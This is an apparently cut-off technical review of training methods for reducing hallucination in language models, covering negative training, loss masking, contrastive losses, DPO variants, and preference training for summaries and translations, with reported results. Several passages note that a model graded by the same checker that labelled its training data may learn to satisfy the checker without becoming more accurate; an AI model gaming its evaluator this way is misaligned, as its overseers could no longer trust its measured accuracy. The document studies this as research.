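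Models also tend to replace a rejected answer with a particular alternative when the rejection is in the prompt. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the normal question correctly, it repeated that answer, such as Madrid, in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model, and in about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the open models they examined did change their answer, "not" weakened the components that retrieve Madrid and activated neurons that promote a particular alternative, such as Paris. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, so Yoon and colleagues designed a loss that requires a larger shift for more confident answers. It reduced these errors with less harm to other abilities than standard fine-tuning.

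### Targeted negative training

Neither the unlikelihood term nor a direct penalty on log p specifies where the removed probability should go. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, proposed a loss that does. It sets the marked token's probability to zero in the original model's distribution $p^{o}$, rescales the rest, and trains the new model to match the result:

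$$p^{\mathrm{new}}_t(x) \propto p^{o}_t(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is not marked}], \qquad L = \sum_t D\bigl(p^{\mathrm{new}}_t, p_{\theta,t}\bigr)$$

Here D measures the difference between two probability distributions. Where nothing is marked, the target is the original distribution, so the loss discourages any other change. In the example with three answers, the target is 0.6 for the second falsehood and 0.4 for the truth. The method keeps the model's remaining preferences, including the wrong ones.

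Zhang and colleagues tested this on T5, a 220-million-parameter model they had trained to summarise news articles. An automatic rule found hallucinations in 21.3% of its summaries. They marked the hallucinated words in summaries of the training articles and retrained the model with each loss, while also training every version on the unmarked words. They then compared versions that had cut the hallucination rate by at least 75%.

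| | Summaries with a hallucination | Summaries identical to the original model's | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.3% | 100% | 76 | 0 |
| Direct penalty on log p | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 3.4% | 8.2% | 127 | 324 |
| Targeted negative training | 3.7% | 7.3% | 99 | 67 |

Every method removed more than 80% of the hallucinations that the rule could find, but each also changed more than 90% of the summaries, although only about a fifth had contained a hallucination. At this level of reduction, the targeted loss stayed no closer to the original summaries than unlikelihood did, but it added far fewer obvious defects. At smaller reductions, it changed the summaries less than the other losses did. On a one-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, this advantage lasted until hallucinations had fallen by about 50%.

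The same rule marked the training examples and graded the results, so the model may have improved its score partly by learning to avoid what the rule detects. The comparison also doesn't show whether the new summaries were more accurate or just left out more details. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could make other, unmarked bad words more common, as happens to the second falsehood in the example. A developer can mark those words in a further round and train again, since the order in which training suppresses unwanted tokens doesn't affect the target.

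### Whether a model can learn the text it should avoid

To avoid a specific text, a model may have to store information about it. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) tested whether that information could later make the text more likely, using passwords of 16 tokens with 26 possibilities for each token.

Roger first trained Pythia-160M to write random passwords after the word "regular", then used DPO to make 2,560 particular passwords very improbable after that word. In the last phase, the model learned to write 95% of those passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued. It was never trained to write the other 5% in any context.

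Those passwords nevertheless became more likely after "reverse". At the best point in the last phase, the average probability of each correct token was 13% higher than chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. The effect was consistent over eight runs but appeared only in some models, and only when Roger used the two prefixes and froze half of the network during the DPO phase. The experiment shows that training against a text can teach a model the text. It is weak evidence that models trained against ordinary falsehoods will repeat them, because the last phase explicitly rewarded the model for using similar negative examples.

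### Suppression without discrimination

A more common risk is that the model produces less text without getting better at distinguishing when it should produce any. This is easy to see in speech recognition, where the correct output for audio without speech is an empty transcript. Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, contains a language model that generates the transcript, and it often outputs invented phrases such as "thank you for watching" for silence or music.

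In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) measured how often Whisper models invent words and how often they correctly transcribe such phrases when someone actually says them. The developer Mesolitica had fine-tuned one checkpoint for Malay, and that checkpoint's training included non-speech audio.

| | Whisper turbo | Mesolitica's version of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over silence | 59.5% | 16.7% |
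| Wrote words over music | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words over other non-speech sounds | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Recovered phrases actually spoken | 68.0% | 41.1% |

Zolkepli lists turbo as the model the checkpoint came from, but compares the checkpoint with the larger Whisper large-v3, which produced words for 61.9% of the silent clips and recovered 69.8% of the phrases. The silence test has only 42 clips, so the fall from 59.5% to 16.7% is from 25 clips to 7. The tests on music and other sounds used far more clips and show the same pattern.

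The non-speech audio may not be the only reason for the lost phrases. The test phrases cover 83 languages, and Mesolitica also trained the model on Malay, after which it became much worse at transcribing most other languages.

Zolkepli's own experiment gives better evidence. It compares 33 pairs of fine-tuned versions of Whisper large-v3. Both versions in each pair trained on non-speech audio with empty transcripts and on some ordinary speech, but only one also trained on 22,845 synthetic clips of a voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Adding those clips reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. Across all the pairs, the median reduction was about 12 percentage points and the median improvement was about 19 points.

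The pair that contains Zolkepli's preferred model shows how misleading one measure can be:

| | Wrote words over real recordings without speech | Recovered phrases actually spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Fine-tuned without the spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuned with the spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% |

Someone who tested only for invented words would choose the second model, even though it misses almost half of the phrases. The third model improves on the original in both columns, but every fine-tuned version did worse than the original on a test of 58 languages. Some of the improvement in recovery may come from training on the same kind of synthetic voice used in the test.

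Adding the clips also lowered the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%. Zolkepli regards this shift as part of how the method works. But a comparison with 22,845 clips of unrelated speech would show whether the method depends on these particular phrases or just on more speech.

The model learned by maximum likelihood to write nothing, which is like teaching a chatbot to say "I don't know". None of this training used an explicit negative term to make a false transcript less probable. The image models in the *FINER* experiments also needed both kinds of example.

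### Leaving false passages out of the loss

Training data sometimes includes false statements on purpose, for example to show a model how to notice and correct its own mistakes. But maximum likelihood also trains the model to write those mistakes. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found a similar problem with RL in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, when a correct final answer earns a reward for the whole response. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in their models' reasoning contained a false claim, and the reward made those claims more probable too.

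The researchers turned such claims into multiple-choice questions and tested six models before and after the training step that rewarded each claim. The models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose the false claim, compared with 0.17 points for false claims about questions that were not in the training data. Retracting a claim later in the reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers caution that a model that chooses a false claim from a list wouldn't necessarily write it unprompted. However, the log-probability of the false claims also rose sharply after the training step.

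Loss masking is meant to prevent this. The false passage stays in the text that the model reads, but its tokens don't count in the loss. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, used masking to train models to check their own answers. Each training example had five stages:

1. The model answers a factual question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question to test that answer.
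3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, with the related question and answer in view.
5. A judge decides whether the first and second answers to the original question agree. If they don't, the example ends with an abstention.

If $H_j$ is 1 for a stage with a false answer and 0 for any other, the masked loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\;\sum_{t \in s_j} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

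where $s_j$ is the set of token positions in stage j. The model learns to write the check and the verdict, but not the false answers themselves.

The researchers trained eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA. They compared the method with knowledge probing, which trains a model to abstain on questions that it had answered wrongly. These are averages over the eight models:

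| Of all test questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| Knowledge probing | 53% | 9% | 38% |
| Self-checking, no masking | 59% | 10% | 30% |
| Self-checking, false stages masked | 63% | 12% | 25% |

Self-checking removed well over half of the wrong answers and kept more of the right ones than knowledge probing did. The model got fewer questions right than before, so it learned no new facts.

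The effect of masking itself is less clear. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training without it reinforces the false content. With masking, all eight models gave more right answers, but wrong answers became more common in five models and less common in three. On average, the masked models answered more often, and about 65% of the extra answers were right. That is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.9 times the credit for a right one, but not under the 90% rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.

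The result could still be consistent with reinforcement. A model that has learned to write false first answers might detect more disagreements and abstain more often, so the damage would appear as fewer right answers. Atmakuru and Goyal's measurements support the reason for masking more directly than this comparison does.

### Adding labelled counterexamples

Masking stops a model from learning to write a falsehood, but doesn't train it to avoid the falsehood. Counterexamples do, by pairing a bad input with the response the model should give. *DARWIN 1.5* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used them in a language model for materials science. After fine-tuning on questions about whether a given composition forms a glass, the model would reply "FALSE" to the input "farmer", which isn't a material.

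The team added invalid inputs like this one to sets of 500 training examples for five tasks, and trained the model to reject them. When invalid inputs made up 5% of the data, or about 25 examples, hallucinations on 100 invalid test inputs fell by approximately 100%. Performance on ordinary questions stayed stable when the share of invalid inputs was small.

This is a narrow kind of hallucination. The model learned to recognise inputs that are not materials, which is much easier than recognising which real materials it lacks enough information about. The experiment didn't measure whether counterexamples reduced false values for real materials. The model might still guess those values, as happened when Shi and colleagues trained on unanswerable mathematics problems.

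In another experiment, the team did not label the false data. They trained the model to predict band gaps, an electronic property of materials, and added data from three other tasks in which they had replaced the true values with random ones. The average error on band gaps rose from 0.386 to 0.659 electronvolts. When they also replaced the names of the materials with random letters, the extra data reduced the error, perhaps because it still taught the model the format of the task. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar difference between realistic names and random codes.

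### Contrastive losses on internal representations

The methods so far change the probabilities of tokens. A contrastive loss can instead act on a model's hidden states, moving the representations of true texts closer together and those of false texts further away. A common form is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(h,h^{+})/\tau}}{e^{s(h,h^{+})/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(h,h^{-}_k)/\tau}}$$

Here h and h⁺ are two correct texts, such as two accurate summaries of an article, and each h⁻ is a false one. The function s measures similarity, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1, the two correct summaries have a similarity of 0.8, and a single false summary has a similarity of 0.6 to the first correct one. The loss is then 0.13, and it falls to 0.002 if training lowers the false summary's similarity to 0.2.

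This loss doesn't directly lower the probability of the false summary. The model still needs the ordinary loss to learn how to turn its hidden states into words, and it could separate the two summaries internally without changing how often it writes the false one. Separation alone is not enough, because the activity of small sets of neurons can already predict errors in models that still make them.

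*CLIFF* (2021) applied a contrastive loss to summarisation. It used reference summaries as the correct texts, and altered versions of them or flawed output from other systems as the false ones. In both automatic tests and human ratings, its summaries were consistently more factually accurate than those from competing methods, on more than one dataset and with different underlying models. The models predate ChatGPT, and the errors were contradictions of an article given to the model, so the results provide little evidence about recall of obscure facts.

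*Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022) introduces MixCL, which applies the contrast to short spans of text. According to the review *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), MixCL collects false or irrelevant knowledge for a conversation, mixes spans of it with spans of correct knowledge to make new examples, and trains the model to avoid the tokens in the incorrect spans. The model can therefore learn which part of a sentence is wrong, while a loss on whole summaries only indicates that the summary contains an error.

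When MixCL was trained without its contrastive term, its knowledge score, which measures how many words a response shares with the relevant reference text, fell from 22.3 to 19.1 on conversation topics that had appeared in training and from 18.0 to 16.9 on new topics. The term's benefit was about a third as large on new topics, which suggests that much of it was specific to the topics in training. The knowledge score doesn't measure how often the model hallucinates, because a response can share many words with a reference and still get the key fact wrong. Human judges did, however, rate MixCL's responses as more factual than those of earlier methods that rely on a language model's own knowledge.

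Contrastive decoding has a similar name but involves no training. While a model writes, the method compares its probability for each possible next token with that of a weaker model, and favours tokens whose probability is much higher under the stronger model. Like Likra, it uses a ratio of two probabilities. To avoid Likra's problem with nonsensical tokens, it considers only those that are reasonably likely under the stronger model, such as those with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. The model's weights stay the same, so the method can't teach it a fact or remove one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that controlling a model with a second one requires at least one extra computation for every token.

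## Training on pairs of a truer and a falser answer

Unlikelihood training and the other token-level losses need labels for which words are false, but direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only a label for the better of two answers. DPO has usually reduced hallucination when the label marks the truer answer, but has often increased it on ordinary preference data, where a judge may favour a confident falsehood.

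### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a standard model of how people choose. Each answer has a hidden reward, and a judge prefers one answer to another with probability σ(d), where d is the difference between their rewards and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal rewards give an even chance, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. DPO defines an answer's reward as β times the log of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Making the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible then gives the loss

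$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where x is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy.

The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, weighting both by β times σ(r_l − r_w), where r_w is the preferred answer's reward and r_l is the rejected answer's. The σ term starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model separates the answers. If β is 0.1 and the gap between the two log ratios reaches 50, the term is 0.007, and the pair has almost no effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause a model to degenerate.

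### When both answers lose probability

The loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the two outcomes below have the same loss:

| | Start | Preferred answer gains | Both answers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Rejected answer | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| All other answers | 60% | 56% | 89% |
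| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. The fall is harmless if the probability goes to another good answer, but the loss does not require that.

Displacement happens because the gradient pushes the two answers in opposite directions, though the model computes both with mostly the same parameters. To score a token, the model multiplies each entry of its hidden state by the matching entry of that token's vector and adds up the products. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 0) for "Yes", and training is meant to raise "No" relative to "Never". The gradient moves the hidden state along the first vector minus the second, which is (−1, −1). A step of (−1, −1) changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes"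 by +1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell to as little as 0.01 from 0.85, and the probability of "Yes" rose. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of the same word. With longer answers, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on pairs that compare two ways of abstaining might reduce abstention in the same way.

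*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the effect on held-out test data as well as on the training examples. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, which moves probability to the model's most likely outputs, can add to it when the rejected answer is already unlikely.

Pairs for factual training often differ in only a name or a date. If the preferred biography gives the birth year as 1951 and the rejected one gives 1955, training could lower the probability of both years and raise that of 1953. One remedy is to add the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss on the preferred answer. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues got better results by removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar hidden states. Similar wording did not reliably identify those pairs.

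### Pairs from claim checking or self-consistency

Checking facts by hand takes time and money. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier project in which professionals took about nine minutes to check each biography and charged about $2,000 for 505 of them. Their method, FactTune, labels pairs automatically. The model writes several answers to a prompt, GPT-3.5 splits each answer into separate claims, and a scoring method estimates how many of the claims are true. The answer with the higher score in each pair becomes the preferred one. Ten biographies of one person make 45 pairs, so 296 people give about 13,000 pairs.

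One scoring method uses a small model to check each claim against the Wikipedia article on the subject, and the score is the share of claims that the article supports. The other method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those answers that match the most common one.

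Consistency is a reasonable substitute for truth only if the model is well calibrated. The method can remove guesses, but not errors the model makes consistently. If the model names Sydney as Australia's capital in 18 of 20 samples, the claim scores 0.9 and training reinforces the error.

The table gives the average number of claims per response for Llama-2-7B. The fine-tuned model had been trained to imitate example answers but had no preference training.

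| Correct / wrong claims per response | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| FactTune, Wikipedia check | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| FactTune, self-consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Training with Wikipedia labels cut wrong claims by about half or more compared with the fine-tuned model, and increased correct claims. Training with consistency labels also reduced wrong claims, but it slightly reduced correct ones too. Tian and colleagues report error rates 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. The biographies also contained two fewer correct claims than Llama-2-Chat's, so part of that improvement came from the model saying less.

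None of the 59 people in the biography test appeared in FactTune's training data, so the extra correct claims about them must be facts the model had already learned. FactTune changed which facts the model stated, as one would expect if the model can partly distinguish facts it has learned from guesses.

The Wikipedia checker both labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the model could have learned to score well with the checker without becoming more accurate. But human raters found a similar improvement. For Llama-1-7B, they judged 58% of the claims in biographies correct before the training and 85% after. The style also changed. Sentences became simpler and less conversational, and facts sometimes appeared out of chronological order.

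### Truer text that the model could not have written

FactTune's pairs come from the model's own answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that a model made more wrong claims after training on preferred answers that were truer than it could write unaided. They gave Llama-2-7B access to retrieved documents, which raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 39% to 55%. They then used those biographies as preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as rejected answers. After DPO, the model without retrieval made 34.9 wrong claims per biography, up from 23.7, and slightly fewer correct ones. When both answers in each pair were unaided and an automatic fact-checker chose between them, wrong claims fell from 21.8 to 20.7 and correct claims rose from 13.4 to 15.4.

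Lin and colleagues attribute the harm to facts that the model didn't know, which matches Gekhman and colleagues' results with ordinary fine-tuning. The pairs were also flawed because the preferred answer always came from the system with retrieval. The model could lower its loss by learning to include as much specific detail as that system did, but without the retrieved documents it would have to invent the details.

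The full method, FLAME, applies the lesson to Llama-2-70B as a general assistant. A model first sorts prompts into those that need facts, such as a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig on the moon. For the factual prompts, fine-tuning uses the base model's own answers instead of human ones. DPO then uses two sets of pairs, one ranked by how well the answers follow instructions and the other by how true they are. Lin and colleagues dropped pairs from the second set if the answers differed too much in how well they followed instructions. The last column below shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each model's answers to those of the model trained with standard DPO.

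| Llama-2-70B | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Preferred to standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27% |
| The same, then standard DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| The same, then DPO on factual pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 41% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51% |

Standard DPO made the model's answers longer and more helpful, but most of the added claims were false. Training only on factual pairs reduced the false claims but also made the answers shorter and less helpful. FLAME avoided that drawback, and the model trained with it made 19% fewer false claims than the standard DPO model and slightly more correct ones.

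More than half of the claims in FLAME's biographies were still wrong, and it made more wrong claims than the model did before any DPO. The base model, prompted with a few examples, made 13.5 wrong claims and 15.3 correct ones per biography. FLAME therefore recovered part of the accuracy lost in standard post-training, partly by giving less detail about obscure people, such as the actor Marianne McAndrew.

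### Correcting the labels in ordinary preference data

Collecting new pairs is expensive, so Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) repaired an existing set in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. In such data, an annotator may have preferred an answer that praises Sydney as the capital of Australia to the correct one-word answer, "Canberra".

Their method, F-DPO, adds a label h to each answer, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. When the preferred answer has a hallucination and the rejected one doesn't, the method swaps them. It leaves every other pair in its original order. It then subtracts a margin from the gap that DPO measures:

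$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\bigr), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

Here m is the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, and λ is 100 in the main experiments. After the swaps, Δh is 1 for pairs with one factual and one false answer. For all other pairs, Δh is 0 and the loss is the same as in standard DPO.

The margin keeps the training signal strong for longer. With β = 0.1, the σ term in the gradient's weight starts at nearly 1 instead of 0.5. At m = 50 it is still 0.99, compared with 0.007 in standard DPO, and it falls to 0.5 only at m = 100. The model therefore keeps learning to separate true answers from false ones long after standard DPO would have nearly stopped. However, the margin also removes much of the protection that Rafailov and colleagues' weighting provides. The loss still doesn't require the preferred answer to gain probability.

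The training set had 45,000 pairs based on a public collection of preferences. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and a language model wrote extra false ones by inserting two or three subtle errors into correct answers. In 20,000 of the final pairs, the preferred answer was factual and the rejected one was not. The researchers trained seven models and had GPT-4o-mini score their answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate below is the share of answers that scored under 5.

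| Hallucination rate | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO, which is contrastive, raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, so contrast alone does not reduce hallucination. Swapping the labels on the mislabelled pairs, without changing the loss, lowered the rate in all five models tested. In Qwen2-7B, it fell from 23.8% under standard DPO to 17.6%, just below the rate before training. Label errors therefore explain much of the harm from standard DPO. The larger gains in the Qwen and Llama models came when the researchers added the margin.

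F-DPO did better than standard DPO in every model, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than before training, and Gemma-2-9B barely improved.

The size of the gains is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. If it mistakes a falsehood for fact, it will label that falsehood as factual and later give the trained model a higher score for repeating it. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they also reflected qualities other than truth. When a prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, an answer that complied got 1 out of 10 for factuality, on the grounds that it promoted illegal acts, and a refusal got 9. The instructions for labelling the training data also counted vague or incomplete answers as hallucinations.

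Qwen3-8B has the most striking result, but the judge also rated 49% of its original answers on the held-out prompts as inadequate, so false facts may not have been its main problem there. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, its hallucination rate rose from only 1.7% before F-DPO to 3.0% after. Three other models improved on that set, and three changed by about one response each.

TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, gives better evidence because it has a fixed answer key. Qwen2.5-14B chose the right option for 50.0% of questions before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. Fine-tuning it on factually correct answers alone lowered its score to 39.3%. Contrasting true answers with false ones therefore helped where imitating true ones did not, at least when the model had to choose from a list.

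Chaduvula and colleagues scored whole responses and didn't count claims, so the results don't show whether the models made more true claims or just fewer risky ones. The same judge rated all seven models as more helpful on the held-out prompts after F-DPO, so the models probably didn't just say less. On TruthfulQA, however, the researchers describe the written answers as more cautious and concise.

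### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, applied DPO to base models, before any other post-training. They argue that models hallucinate because common facts crowd out rare ones. Suppose the training text states 1,000 times that brand A's shoes are red and once that brand B's are blue. A model that ignores the brand and continues "shoes are" with "red" has an average loss on the colour of only 0.008. Learning the exception would barely reduce that loss, even though the model is wrong about brand B every time.

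This shows that the pressure to learn rare facts is weak, but not that a model with room for both facts would fail to learn the rare one. It also doesn't apply to facts that never appear in the training text. In the brand example, the training text is all true and includes the right answer, so the error differs from those the singleton bound covers.

The method tries to lower the probability of the common answer before teaching the rare one. To find what the model wrongly prefers, Liu and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of only one. They collected the answers that the model most often produced for each type of question, such as "What is the capital of …?", and kept the top 20. Each training question then got five wrong answers from that list. The total loss is

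$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CT}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CT}}$ is the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss on the question with its correct answer, and λ here sets the weight of that loss.

The questions in the two tests below are mostly about obscure subjects. Liu and colleagues took them from PopQA and from a set based on Wikidata.

| Right, of all questions | Qwen3-4B, PopQA | Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | Qwen3-8B, Wikidata |
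|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.1% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 24.0% |
| Correct answers only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 37.4% | 31.5% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 13.1% | 33.8% | 38.5% |
| Both | 37.7% | 48.6% | 46.2% | 47.6% |

Combining DPO with the ordinary loss worked best throughout. On PopQA, DPO alone left the models worse than before, as likelihood displacement would. Liu and colleagues say that when the correct answer is very improbable, DPO further lowers the probability of the wrong answer but does not raise the probability of the correct one. Adding the ordinary loss raises the correct answer's probability.

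The benefit of training on wrong answers depended on which ones the researchers chose. When they used the most popular answers in the dataset instead of those the model itself favoured, Qwen3-4B reached only 24.8% on PopQA, compared with 30.0% when trained on correct answers alone. Some of those popular answers were probably easy negatives, which can also cause squeezing.

These gains measure how well a model memorises answers it was trained on, because the tested facts were in the training data. The training set repeats PopQA three times to make about 38,000 examples, which is almost exactly three times the 12,518 questions in the PopQA evaluation, and Liu and colleagues describe no held-out questions. Negative examples made memorisation more effective, which is useful for a developer who has a list of facts to teach. But the experiment did not test facts outside that list or whether the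 model abstains, so it does not show that the models hallucinate less about facts in general.

The tables in *PretrainRL* also report hit ratio (HR, not to be confused with hallucination rate), the share of questions for which the right answer appears anywhere among 50 candidates from beam search. For Qwen3-4B on PopQA, it rose from 31.6% to 66.4% with the full method and fell to 18.1% with DPO alone. A hit is weaker evidence of latent knowledge than Liu and colleagues suggest. In one of their examples, the right answer ranked 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³.

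The training mostly preserved other abilities. Qwen3-4B lost less than half a point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but nearly 6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks.

### Summaries

A model can see the document it is summarising, so missing knowledge does not explain errors in the summary. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) made pairs of nearly identical summaries, for example from the two most probable outputs of beam search. They scored each summary with two automatic measures of consistency and kept a pair only if both measures scored the same summary higher. This removed 27% to 37% of the pairs.

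They trained four models with DPO and tested them with AlignScore, a third measure that was not used in the labelling. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, the score of BART, a small model from before ChatGPT, rose from 61.9 to 86.6 out of 100, and that of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 86.1 to 88.7. On summaries of Reddit posts, training on general human preferences lowered the scores of all three models tested, while training on the consistency pairs raised them.

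Part of the gain came from leaving out detail. When ChatGPT compared the summaries for overall quality, it preferred those from before DPO in seven of eight cases. It described the earlier summaries as having more detail, some of it excessive, and the later ones as leaving details out. It also rated more of the later summaries as free of errors. Ye and colleagues didn't count correct claims, so their results are evidence that the later summaries had fewer false details, but not that they had more true ones.

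BART scored higher when the summaries in each pair were more alike, reaching 86.6 with pairs that were 94% similar and 72.0 with pairs that were 35% similar. Razin and colleagues' warning about similar answers need not conflict with this result, because they measured similarity in the model's hidden states, which shared wording does not reliably predict. Near-identical summaries leave the model little to learn from except the factual difference, whereas the retrieval-based pairs in the *FLAME* pilot differed in many other ways.

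### Translations

The clearest cases of a model hallucinating less without saying less come from translation, where omitting part of the source is itself a mistake. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) had ALMA-7B-R, a 7-billion-parameter model, translate millions of English news sentences into five languages. An automatic detector flagged translations with little relation to the source. For each one, the researchers sampled 40 new translations from the same model and picked the one closest in meaning to the source. If that translation passed the detector, it became the preferred answer, and the flagged one became the rejected answer.

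Tang and colleagues trained on about 16,600 such pairs, mixed with pairs about general quality. Their loss was contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which resembles DPO but drops the frozen copy of the model and adds the ordinary loss on the preferred answer. Hallucinations fell by 96% on average across the five languages and by 89% in three languages that were absent from the training pairs. General translation quality stayed the same. They report that the contrastive part of the loss was crucial for making hallucinations less likely.

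Hallucinations were rare even before training, occurring in 0.46% of sentences for Chinese and 0.01% for German, or only 39 of half a million German test sentences. They were also gross errors, which are easier to detect than a wrong date. The same detector selected the training pairs and measured the result, but native speakers confirmed serious errors in 97% of the Chinese translations it flagged and 87% of the German ones.

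Training against smaller errors requires more accurate labels. In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the usual quality scores for translations often miss partial hallucinations and omissions when the text is fluent. They had a language model judge how completely each translation matched its source, then multiplied the quality score by 1.0 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial one, and 0.1 for none. A fluent translation that scores 90 but has a small mismatch then drops to 63, below a plainer but faithful one at 75.

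For each source sentence, the researchers ranked eight translations and made four pairs, matching the best with the worst, the second-best with the second-worst, and so on. The closer pairs show the model subtle errors that pairing only the best with the worst would leave out.

| GemmaX2-28-9B, average over six language directions | Share of the source preserved | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.1% | 87.2 |
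| Fine-tuned on the best translations | 96.8% | 87.8 |
| CPO with ordinary quality labels | 97.1% | 88.6 |
| M2PO | 97.9% | 89.7 |

The trained model left out less of the source, with the missing share falling from 3.9% to 2.1%, so its translations didn't improve by omitting things. Fine-tuning on the best translations alone achieved less than half of that reduction. But the first column measures omissions, not additions, so the results are only indirect evidence that the model invents less.

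## Reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers

The pairs in DPO usually stay fixed during training, so they can't cover new errors that the model starts to make. RL keeps sampling new answers from the current model and scoring them. Its effect on hallucination depends heavily on the score given to "I don't know". Rewards that score abstention above a wrong answer have cut errors by more than half in several experiments, but some have also taught models to refuse nearly every question.

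### Group-relative policy optimization

Most of this work uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, and a program or a judge model gives each answer a reward $r_i$. GRPO then calculates the answer's advantage, which is its distance from the group's mean reward, usually divided by the standard deviation:

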